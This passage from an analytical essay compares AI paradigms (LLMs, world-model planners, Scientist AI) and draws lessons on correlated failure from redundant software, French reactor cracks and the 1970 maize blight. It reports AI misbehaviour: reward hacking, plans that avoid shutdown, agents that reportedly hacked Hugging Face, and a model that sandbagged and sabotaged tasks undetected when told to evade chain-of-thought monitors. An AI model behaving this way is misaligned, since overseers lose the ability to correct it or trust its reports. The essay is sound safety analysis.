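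The paper's social drives are supposed to counteract this. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer might build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on things like whether nearby humans are happy and whether anyone is praising the robot. Engineers train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. An agent could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, because they would be nearby, happy and grateful.

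No one would have labelled a scene like that, so it would fall far outside the frozen network's training data. The critic has the same problem with plans unlike any the agent has tried. Searching makes both problems worse because it selects the plans with the lowest estimated cost, including those that look good only because of an error. In another of Byrnes's examples, an agent edits films of happy people and discovers that a certain odd texture gets an extremely good rating.

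Suppose a planner compares plans that are equally good, and its estimate of each contains a random error from a normal distribution. On average, the plan it chooses will look better than it is by about 2.5 standard deviations if it compares 100 plans, 3.2 if it compares 1,000, and 4.9 if it compares a million. A more thorough search therefore leads to larger overestimates. Differentiable modules may add to the problem, since researchers use gradients to find images that fool image classifiers, and a planner could find overrated plans in the same way.

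One remedy is to penalise plans that are too unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in this but points out that it would also stop an agent from having new ideas, which is the main reason for building one. LeCun suggests in his Harvard lecture that a planner could consider the worst of several predicted outcomes instead of the average. This helps only if the world model's predictions include the bad outcome, so it doesn't protect against a model that is confidently wrong.

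One reader of Byrnes's critique replied that the cost module would receive the world model's abstract representation rather than raw video, so strange textures might matter less. Byrnes agreed that this could help a little, but thought people would find abstract states harder to label. He also asked how a fixed module could keep reading representations that change as the world model learns.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to LeCun's architecture, including an extra module called an altruism controller. Its author admits that these changes would not make it provably safe, but says the same of the usual methods for training LLMs, including human feedback. In a comment to Byrnes, the author also suggested letting the upper levels of the world model change very little over any five-year period so that people and their monitoring tools could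 keep up, but a company with competitors is unlikely to accept that limit.

Byrnes does see one advantage in this kind of system. Its designers know which part predicts the world and which part evaluates plans, even if each consists of a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret. This allows safety measures that would make no sense for an LLM.

Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, applies his argument to every system that chooses its actions mainly by reinforcement learning or by searching through plans, and names AMI Labs as one of the companies building them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) He considers LLMs less dangerous than these systems. A program of this kind pursues whatever its code rewards, which may differ from what the programmer intended. In one experiment, a student used simulated evolution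 to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The evolved program made moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed, and it won by default.

The student could laugh at this and fix it. Byrnes accepts that developers may also see bad behaviour in more powerful systems before it is too late, but doubts that they could fix it in the same way. Programmers have so far closed each loophole after an algorithm found it, in settings where it could do no real damage. Agents that carry out inventive plans in the real world could do serious damage before programmers closed the loophole.

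The tic-tac-toe case is good evidence that such algorithms exploit loopholes, but weaker evidence that a powerful one would try to escape human control. Byrnes infers that from theory. He also says that human brains choose actions by reinforcement learning and search, yet most people care about others. He concludes that a safe version of these algorithms probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to build it. If he is right that nobody knows, replacing LLMs with world-model planners would increase the risk, as in the earlier example where world models had an 18% danger and LLMs 10%.

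### LeCun on takeover and extinction

LeCun thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. Even among humans, he says in the Harvard lecture, intelligence does not go with a desire to dominate. He expects engineers to get objectives right through trial and error in sandboxes (closed test environments), and he compares the work to making laws. If criminals obtained a powerful AI, he says, the good side's "AI police" would defeat it. This assumes that safe systems can stop a dangerous one, so it does not address the case where a single system's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

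Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried at all about AI wiping out humanity. He was also not worried about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. He said that the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked, the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed, and such incidents are entirely preventable. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that he worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out of the market.

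Flaws in the sandboxes explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company. If the agents were doing what OpenAI asked, then the request had consequences OpenAI did not intend, which is the problem Byrnes describes. The incident also counts against LeCun's proposal to rely on sandboxes to make new designs safe, though he could fairly answer that better engineers would have built better sandboxes.

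Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, disagrees with him about extinction. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's view that an AI may derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, even if nobody gave it a malicious goal. LeCun's planner also derives subgoals, as in the journey to Paris. Its guardrails would check each one, but an engineer would first have to define what makes a subgoal harmful.

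### Human text and readable reasoning

One argument that LLMs are easier to keep safe is that they first learn by imitating human writing, so their answers tend to be things a person might say or do. Users can also give them instructions in ordinary language. An instruction to book the cheapest flight has many unstated conditions, such as not stealing a ticket, and an LLM's training text includes examples of how people usually understand such requests. The programmer of a planner would have to write these conditions into its cost function.

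LeCun notes that a model trained to imitate also copies bad behaviour from its training data. Training that rewards correct answers moves models away from pure imitation. Byrnes thinks this reward training still explains only a small part of what LLMs do, but suspects it makes them somewhat more ruthless. The more of it developers use, the weaker the argument that imitation makes LLMs safer.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the safety researcher Paul Christiano observed that developers build language-model agents from parts that solve tasks people can understand and pass on the results in a form people can read. One call to a model might draft a plan, another might search for information and a third might check the result, with messages in English between them that a supervisor can read. Christiano was tentatively positive about improving such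 agents, though he hesitated to speed up their development for the sake of safety.

A commenter on the post expected developers to take the quicker route of training the whole agent at once on complicated tasks. Its parts would then not need to communicate in a form people can follow, which the commenter ranked among the worst ways for AI to develop. Someone replied that language models were still much closer to doing useful work through readable steps than in any other way.

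The chain of thought gives supervisors a similar opportunity inside a single model. A standard LLM does a fixed amount of computing for each token, so it cannot finish a long calculation in one pass. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. A monitor, which may be another AI model, can check this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

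*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why monitorability is fragile. Different training rewards could change how a model writes its reasoning, and a different architecture could let it reason without writing. To track such changes, the paper proposes two measures that an ordinary language model can score. Legibility is how well a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. A legible chain of thought could still omit a necessary step.

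### The decline of readable reasoning

Both kinds of change were in the news in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that part of the model is a looped transformer. In a standard transformer, a token passes once through each layer, and the model must write text before it can work further on a problem. In a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times before the model writes anything. Each pass can advance the reasoning, but the intermediate results are lists of numbers that people cannot read.

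Companies have two commercial reasons to give up some readability by using looped models. Looping saves money, and some studies have found that a looped model can match a standard transformer with 50% to 90% less computing power. Looped models are also harder to copy, because competitors cannot train their own models on reasoning the model never writes out.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning stays legible. He expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, asked Pachocki to lead the way towards an industry standard.

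OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's more detailed safety document, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, calls the decrease in monitorability substantial. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

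The same overview reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. A model that misbehaves less can still be harder to supervise. As a hypothetical example, suppose an older model misbehaves in 20 of 10,000 tasks and monitors catch 90% of these cases, so two go unnoticed. If its successor misbehaves in only ten but monitors catch 70%, three go unnoticed. OpenAI's tests of evasion mostly involved a model that was following instructions to evade. But if the system that raised the flags relied on chains of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it revealed less in them.

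Readable reasoning has already proved useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the models' chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

World-model planners of LeCun's kind produce no written reasoning for a supervisor to read, because they predict and plan in an abstract representation. Engineers can train a separate decoder to turn a predicted state into a picture, as researchers have done for V-JEPA, but the picture shows only what the decoder has learned to show. LeCun's Harvard lecture also describes dialogue systems that would plan in the abstract representation and then use an LLM to put the result into words. A supervisor would be reading a translation of the plan, which might leave out something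 important. LLMs do have an advantage here, but it depends on their reasoning in text, and it shrinks as developers move more of that reasoning out of the text.

### Systems without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. They break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals of its own and very few affordances.

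It would have two parts. The first, which they call a world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. It differs from JEPA in producing explicit explanations with probabilities attached. The second part, an inference machine, uses the theories to answer questions. If D stands for the data, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

P(y | x, D) = Σ_m P(y | x, m) P(m | D),

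which means that each theory m contributes to the answer in proportion to how well the data support it. The system would also treat what people say as something to explain. From a web page that praises a medicine, it would learn that someone wrote the praise, and one possible explanation is that the writer sells the medicine.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to help scientists and as a guardrail for AI agents that others have built. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block it if that probability is too high. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while a rival theory has a 10% probability and implies a 50% chance. The weighted average is about 5.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would allow it.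 In practice, a computer can consider only a small selection of the possible theories, and the one that predicts harm may not be among them.

Using Scientist AI as a guardrail matters for the value of diversity because it could reduce risk without replacing any LLMs. But it would have the problem Byrnes sees in every learned judge, which is that an agent that tries many plans until one passes is in effect searching for the judge's mistakes. Averaging over several theories should make mistakes rarer, but someone still has to define harm, and a very thorough search may find cases where all the theories are wrong.

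It is also unclear whether the system would remain without goals. A user could ask which action is most likely to make a company profitable, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A few lines of software could automate this loop, and the system and the software together would be an agent. Bengio and colleagues recognise that people could misuse the system in this way, so its safety depends on who controls it as well as on how it works. The system might also influence the world through its answers, since a forecast that a bank will fail can cause the bank to fail. Its training would have to avoid rewarding it for forecasts that come true because it made them.

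Competition also pushes developers toward agents, because companies pay for systems that finish tasks, and a system that only gives advice leaves the work to its users. Byrnes predicts that if an AI fails to acquire long-term goals, researchers will treat this as a defect and keep working until they fix it. A non-agentic system could more easily stay in use as a safety component, particularly if regulators or insurers required one, because customers could still buy an agent to do the work.

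### Inspecting, specifying and stopping

The designs also differ in how easily people can stop them. A world-model planner completes its plan before it acts, so a supervisor or another program can reject the plan in advance. However, plans that prevent a shutdown may score better on the planner's objective. An LLM agent usually chooses each step as it goes, and a monitor can halt it between steps, but perhaps no one will see where the steps are leading. Scientist AI does nothing between questions, so there is nothing to interrupt unless someone has put it in a loop.

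| Design | Inspecting it | Specifying what it should do | Stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agent that reasons in words | Easier because people can read much of the reasoning; harder if the model leaves things out or reasons without writing | Easier because users can give instructions in ordinary language; harder because fine-tuning creates tendencies, not firm rules | Easier because a monitor can halt it between steps; harder because the whole plan may not be visible in advance |
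| World-model planner | Easier because engineers know which module predicts and which evaluates; harder because it plans in an abstract representation | Easier because the objective and guardrails are explicit; harder because engineers must turn human values into a calculation, and search exploits the errors | Easier because a supervisor can reject a plan before it starts; harder if preventing a shutdown lowers the cost of a plan |
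| Scientist AI | Easier because it attaches probabilities to explicit theories; harder because a relevant theory may be missing | Easier because it needs only to answer accurately; harder when it serves as a guardrail and someone must define harm | Easier because it has no plan of its own to continue; harder once a user turns it into an agent |

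## What reactors, crops and redundant software show about diversity

Studying the design of one kind of AI can suggest how it might fail, but not how often two kinds would fail at the same time. Other fields have records of simultaneous failures. In the 1980s, software engineers tested whether programs written by different people contain different mistakes. France built its nuclear reactors to a few closely related designs, and in 2021 their operator found cracks that affected many of them. Something similar happened to American maize in 1970.

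### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers can guard against a part wearing out by installing three of the same part, but this doesn't work for programming mistakes, because every copy of a program contains them. In N-version programming, several people write the same program independently, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail on one input in 1,000 will fail together on only one in a million.

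Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a version of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program that had gone through several million tests.

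Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If p_i is the failure rate of version i and the versions fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given test is

P_0 = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_27),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P_1 = P_0 [p_1/(1 − p_1) + … + p_27/(1 − p_27)].

More than one version therefore fails with probability 1 − P_0 − P_1. With the failure rates from the experiment, that is about 127 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and eight versions failed at once on two of the tests.

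| Versions that failed on the same test | Tests predicted by independence | Tests observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | about 18,700 | 15,206 |
| Exactly two | about 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

Programs written far apart still failed on the same tests. One Virginia version failed 323 tests, and a particular Irvine version failed every one of them too. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

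Some of the shared mistakes were easy to explain. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. But *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many other joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

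A likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that every program fails on a tenth of the hard ones, at random, and never on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so independence predicts that two will fail together once in a million. They actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 100 in a million. In general, if θ is the chance that a program fails on a given input, the chance that two programs both fail is

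E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

so any variation in difficulty pushes joint failures above the level that independence predicts. Two AI systems could fail together in this way without having any component in common, if the same unfamiliar situations are hard for both.

The experiment still gives some support to diversity. Knight and Leveson found that voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 700 per million for a single program to about 40. Under the theory's assumption that versions fail independently, the rate would have fallen to about one per million.

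Voting among three versions lies between the two extreme cases, since at least two versions have to fail before the system does. The same data also cover the case where a single failure is enough to cause harm. At least one of the 27 versions failed on 1.6% of the tests, about 23 times the average version's failure rate. If each failure had launched a missile by mistake, running all 27 versions would have been far more dangerous than running one. Shared mistakes would have reduced the danger slightly by concentrating the failures on fewer tests.

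### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They called the programming casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six versions in six programming languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

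Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares outputs, so the number of identical faults matters less than how often versions fail on the same input, which the UCLA team had not published. They also thought the UCLA versions were less diverse than their own, because the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms, whereas theirs described only what the program had to do. They reported that the results of a later NASA experiment, with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, by Eckhardt and colleagues, describes that experiment, in which John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, took part. Voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate in the experiment from 0.6% to 0.02%.

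The critics had a fair point about students, since students wrote the programs in all of these experiments. But the NASA team used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and the correlation remained.

Nobody can confirm that redundant programs fail independently at the level of safety that aviation demands. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify this assumption for extremely reliable systems, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak. US aviation rules, as Knight and Leveson explain them, allow a critical system about one failure in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years of running a single machine. AI researchers have the same difficulty, since they cannot observe enough catastrophes to learn whether two approaches cause them independently.

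Some engineers rely less on voting and design systems to stop when two different programs disagree. In the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land the aircraft with backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. If stopping is safe, an accident requires both programs to make the same mistake, which makes this an all-must-fail case. A company could similarly let an AI agent act only when an LLM and a world-model planner agree that the action is harmless.

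Cost has been the main obstacle to writing more than one version of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that LLMs write programs cheaply. The extra versions will improve reliability only to the extent that the LLMs make different mistakes.

### How one kind of reactor came to dominate

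Nuclear engineers also had several designs to choose from. Most of the world's power reactors are now light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. But in the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), explains the outcome by increasing returns, meaning that a technology improves as more people use it. The US Navy adopted light water early, for submarines, and developed it intensively. That gave light water a lead that rival designs never made up, even though Cowan describes it as a technology considered inferior to others. Deep learning had similar luck with chips designed for video games. Both histories show that a technology's dominance is weak evidence of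 its safety, though neither shows that the winner was more dangerous than the alternatives.

A country that wants nuclear power can either learn from several designs or get better at building one. David and Rothwell (1996) analysed this trade-off in *Standardization, diversity and learning*. Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied it to China, which was then buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers. He argued that the mixture could be a sensible experiment if China deliberately studied the differences, perhaps running the plants before choosing, and then settled on a single design. Some historical evidence supports starting with variety. DeLeon (1976), in *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies*, compared six countries and found that the most successful had typically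 developed several types of reactor.

The gains from building one design repeatedly are easier to measure. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, compared France, where one company managed the construction of every reactor, with the United States, where many companies built a wider range of models. Between 1980 and 2000, the cost per unit of capacity slightly more than doubled in France. In the United States, it rose about fourteenfold between the cheapest reactor, finished in 1972, and the most expensive, finished in 1989. They estimated that the second reactor of a given model costs about 12% less than the first if the same firm builds it, but found no clear saving when the firm or the model changed.

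They also found that reactors took longer to build when more models were under construction at once. One explanation they offer is that the safety authority has to assess each model's risks separately, which slows monitoring and licensing. Nardo worries that AI safety researchers would likewise have to divide their attention among several kinds of system.

France also had an advantage in running the plants. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing* (Lester, 1993) found that American reactors performed considerably worse than they might have, partly because the industry had spread its experience over several types of light-water technology.

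These studies measure cost, time and performance rather than safety. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that innovation, measured by patents, made reactors more expensive. They think this is because most of the innovation went into making reactors safer. A country that repeats an old design to save money may therefore miss safety improvements.

### The cracks in France's reactors

France built 58 reactors of a single type, the pressurised water reactor. By 2000 they produced close to 80% of its electricity, according to Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*. The 56 still operating in 2021 belonged to a few series, each with its own standard design.

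Late that year the operator, EDF, found cracks at Civaux 1 in pipes of the safety injection system, which pumps water into the reactor in an emergency. ASN, France's nuclear safety regulator at the time, explains in its report for 2022 that the cause was stress corrosion, in which a metal under strain cracks in a corrosive environment. Nobody had expected it in these pipes because they were made of a stainless steel thought to resist it. EDF then found similar cracks at Penly 1, which belongs to a different series.

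EDF's routine ultrasonic inspections, which mainly looked for another kind of cracking, had missed some of the damage. Nuclear Engineering International's *Counting the cost of cracking* reports that inspectors had wrongly dismissed earlier signs of stress corrosion as spurious. The inspections could miss the same kind of damage in every reactor that relied on them.

The layout of the pipes was one of the main causes, so reactors with the same design tended to share the flaw. ASN lists 16 reactors as the most vulnerable: all four in the newest series, N4, and all 12 in the P'4 series. EDF shut down about 15 reactors or kept them closed for longer. At one point 12 were out of service because of the corrosion, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue*.

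By August 2022, 32 of France's 56 reactors were offline for corrosion checks or routine maintenance, SpaceWar reported, while Russia was cutting gas exports and electricity prices were soaring. Corrosion was only part of the reason. EDF was also overhauling its fleet and catching up on maintenance it had postponed during the pandemic.

Standardisation also made the problem easier to solve. EDF cut out welds from several reactors, had laboratories carry out more than 110 examinations, and used the results to identify other reactors at risk. It developed an ultrasonic method to measure the depth of the cracks, and decided to replace the most vulnerable pipes on all 16 reactors. If the 56 reactors had been built to a dozen unrelated designs, a flaw in one design would probably have affected fewer reactors, but each investigation would also have taught EDF less about the others.

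The remaining differences within the fleet also helped. ASN counts 32 smaller reactors in older series, and none of these series was among the most vulnerable, although EDF shut down some of the reactors for checks. A modest difference in pipe layout gave more protection against this flaw than the choice of reactor type, which was the same everywhere. How much protection a difference gives depends on where the flaw is. Similarly, training two LLMs differently might keep them from sharing a particular flaw.

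The fleet resembles a different failure case depending on the harm. A meltdown is an any-one-fails case, since one reactor can cause it and the other 55 can't prevent it. A national power shortage is closer to an all-must-fail case, because it happens only if many reactors stop at once. The corrosion caused no nuclear accident, but it threatened the electricity supply.

The two harms also interact, because dangerous reactors are harder for a regulator to close if the country can't do without them. In 2013, ASN warned that France needed enough spare generating capacity to cope with a fault shared by many reactors. A government that discovered a dangerous flaw in LLMs might also struggle to shut them down if hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on them.

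### The maize blight of 1970

To produce hybrid maize, seed companies plant two varieties together and must stop one from pollinating itself. They used to pay workers to remove its tassels, the male flowers, by hand. In the 1950s and 1960s, many switched to plants with a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which prevents them from producing working pollen. Plants inherit this trait from the mother through their mitochondria. By 1970, about 85% of the maize in the United States carried it.

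That year a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread across the country. Its toxin attacks this kind of mitochondria. The United States lost about 15% of its maize crop, worth roughly a billion dollars, and some farmers in the South lost nearly everything.

Farmers had been growing many hybrids from competing companies that differed in most of their genes. This variety gave little protection because the flaw was in the Texas cytoplasm they shared. Breeders could not remove the flaw and keep the benefit, because the same protein stops the plants from making pollen and makes them vulnerable to the toxin. Breeders in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that plants with Texas cytoplasm were unusually susceptible to the disease, but American breeders took this for a local problem.

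The loss was much smaller than the share of vulnerable plants because the fungus needs warm, damp weather and did not reach every field in time. Almost all the damage was to plants with the trait, so about 18% of the vulnerable crop was lost. If only a tenth of the country's maize had carried the trait, the same rate of damage would have destroyed less than 2% of the harvest. The loss would probably have been even lower, because the fungus spreads more slowly when most neighbouring plants resist it.

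A food shortage resembles an all-must-fail case, since healthy fields can make up for a bad harvest elsewhere. In 1970, maize with ordinary cytoplasm limited the damage. Seed companies then went back to it, and to removing tassels by hand, and the danger had largely passed within about two years.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Unlike a cracked pipe during an ultrasound scan, an AI model may behave differently when it is tested, as GPT-6 Astra could when its testers told it to. An AI that knows another system is checking it could also look for arguments or actions that the checker will accept, whereas the programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment could not try to influence the voter. The fungus comes closest to an adversary because it evolved to exploit a weakness, but it did so by chance mutation, without a plan. Diversity that works against accidents may be less effective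 against a system that is looking for a way around it.

Failures also spread differently among AI systems than among reactors. When EDF closed Civaux 1, the other reactors went on running, and a damaged reactor can't attack the rest of the fleet. A dangerous AI might copy itself, break into the computers that run its rivals or persuade their operators to switch them off. The safe systems would then have to survive an attack before they could restrain it, which makes the all-must-fail case harder to achieve than with power stations.

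AI also differs from these cases in the chance to recover from a flaw. Seed companies had a harvest or two to change their product, and EDF found the cracks before a pipe broke. Both could learn after the flaw appeared, which is much of what makes uniformity attractive. A catastrophe that kills most people or permanently removes human control leaves no chance to correct the flaw afterward, so AI developers can count on this kind of learning only for flaws that cause smaller accidents first.

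Diverse AI systems may have fewer flaws in common than these programs and reactors did. The 27 programs all followed the same specification and used the same programming language, and all French reactors are pressurised water reactors. An LLM and a world-model planner both rely on deep learning, but they differ from each other more than those programs or reactors do.

But an alternative has to exist at sufficient scale before anyone needs it. Ordinary maize could quickly replace maize with Texas cytoplasm because seed companies still had the parent plants and knew how to grow them in bulk. France had no comparable reserve in 2022 and had to import electricity. A few small companies building world models could not take over the work of LLMs, however safe their designs were.

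## Experiments on whether different AI models fail together

Researchers can look for shared flaws in AI models much as Knight and Leveson did with programs, by giving many models the same test and comparing their mistakes. Several teams have done so since 2025. Nearly all compared LLMs with other LLMs, so their results are about the diversity of models rather than paradigms. The results are still relevant to paradigm diversity because they indicate how independently the field's models already fail without a second paradigm.

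### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models agree most of the time because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 LLMs answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that picked among the three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. In another dataset, 349 LLMs answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

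Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying network design. In the larger group of models, each of these added about seven percentage points to the rate of agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. One model from Google and one from Writer were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but a match that close is hard to explain unless they have a common origin. Counting developers may therefore overstate the number of separate systems.

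Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way. They compared how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probability each model gives to each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so c_exp is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28. Independent models score 0, and models that always agree with complete confidence score 1.

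One study sorted 130 LLMs into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and on one of the two benchmarks it did so in all 14 subjects. This is a problem for relying on rival LLMs to check one another, because the most capable systems would most need checking.

Better models make fewer mistakes, so they may share fewer in total even if they choose the same answer more often when both are wrong. For example, if two weak models were both wrong on 20% of questions and chose the same answer on 45% of those, they would share a mistake on 9% of all questions. Two stronger models that were both wrong on only 6%, and chose the same answer on 70% of those, would share a mistake on about 4%.

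Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgement could affect a job market. Up to 20 firms used LLMs to rank the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If all the firms used one model, they would choose the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used different LLMs, around 20% got no interview.

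An applicant is shut out only if every firm rejects them, so the simulation has the structure of an all-must-fail case. Using different LLMs gave applicants much of the protection that independent decisions would have, but some were shut out no matter how many models the firms used. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and a low rate of shut-outs is not always desirable in hiring. Variety also had a disadvantage, because applicants who received offers got jobs they liked more when all the firms used one model.

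### When one model judges another

Developers increasingly use one LLM to grade another's work or to monitor it for misbehaviour. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the model, it will miss them. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right and its judge would get 80 right. The judge would also get 15 of the model's 30 missed questions wrong. If it would give the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of those 15, it marks nine mistakes as correct. It also marks five correct answers as wrong because it would have got those questions wrong itself. The model's score is then 74 instead of 70. If the two chose their wrong answers independently, the judge would mark only five mistakes as correct and the score would be 70.

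Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

Goel and colleagues had nine LLMs, relying only on their own knowledge, judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. Each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, a judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% right against 41%). Similarity still predicted the judges' marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

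Differences between models can also help in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues used small models to label data and trained larger models on the labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the small models averaged 79.2% accuracy, while the larger models improved from an average of 75.1% to 82.5%. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed. The researchers could not show that the difference caused the improvement, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without making it worse.

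None of the judged models was trying to deceive its judge, so the experiments measure only unintentional mistakes that the judge missed. A similar judge would be particularly easy for a deceptive model to fool, because the model could use its own assessment of an answer to guess whether the judge would accept it.

The models also worked separately, whereas real agents often interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two ways groups of agents can fail together. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models have the same weaknesses. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking independently. Two models that would make different mistakes alone might therefore make the same one after a conversation, so a second opinion is most useful if the checker gives it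 before seeing the first.

### How much agreement is too much

All these results depend on an assumed baseline for how often independent models would agree. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that a different baseline can change the conclusion. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

The earlier baselines allow for how accurate each model is but not for how hard each question is, which can make unrelated systems fail together, as with the redundant programs. Jo and colleagues therefore used a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

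Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how strongly success on it depends on ability, and Φ is a function that turns the result into a probability. Two models have excess agreement only if their results match more than this formula predicts. With the new baseline, the excess shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

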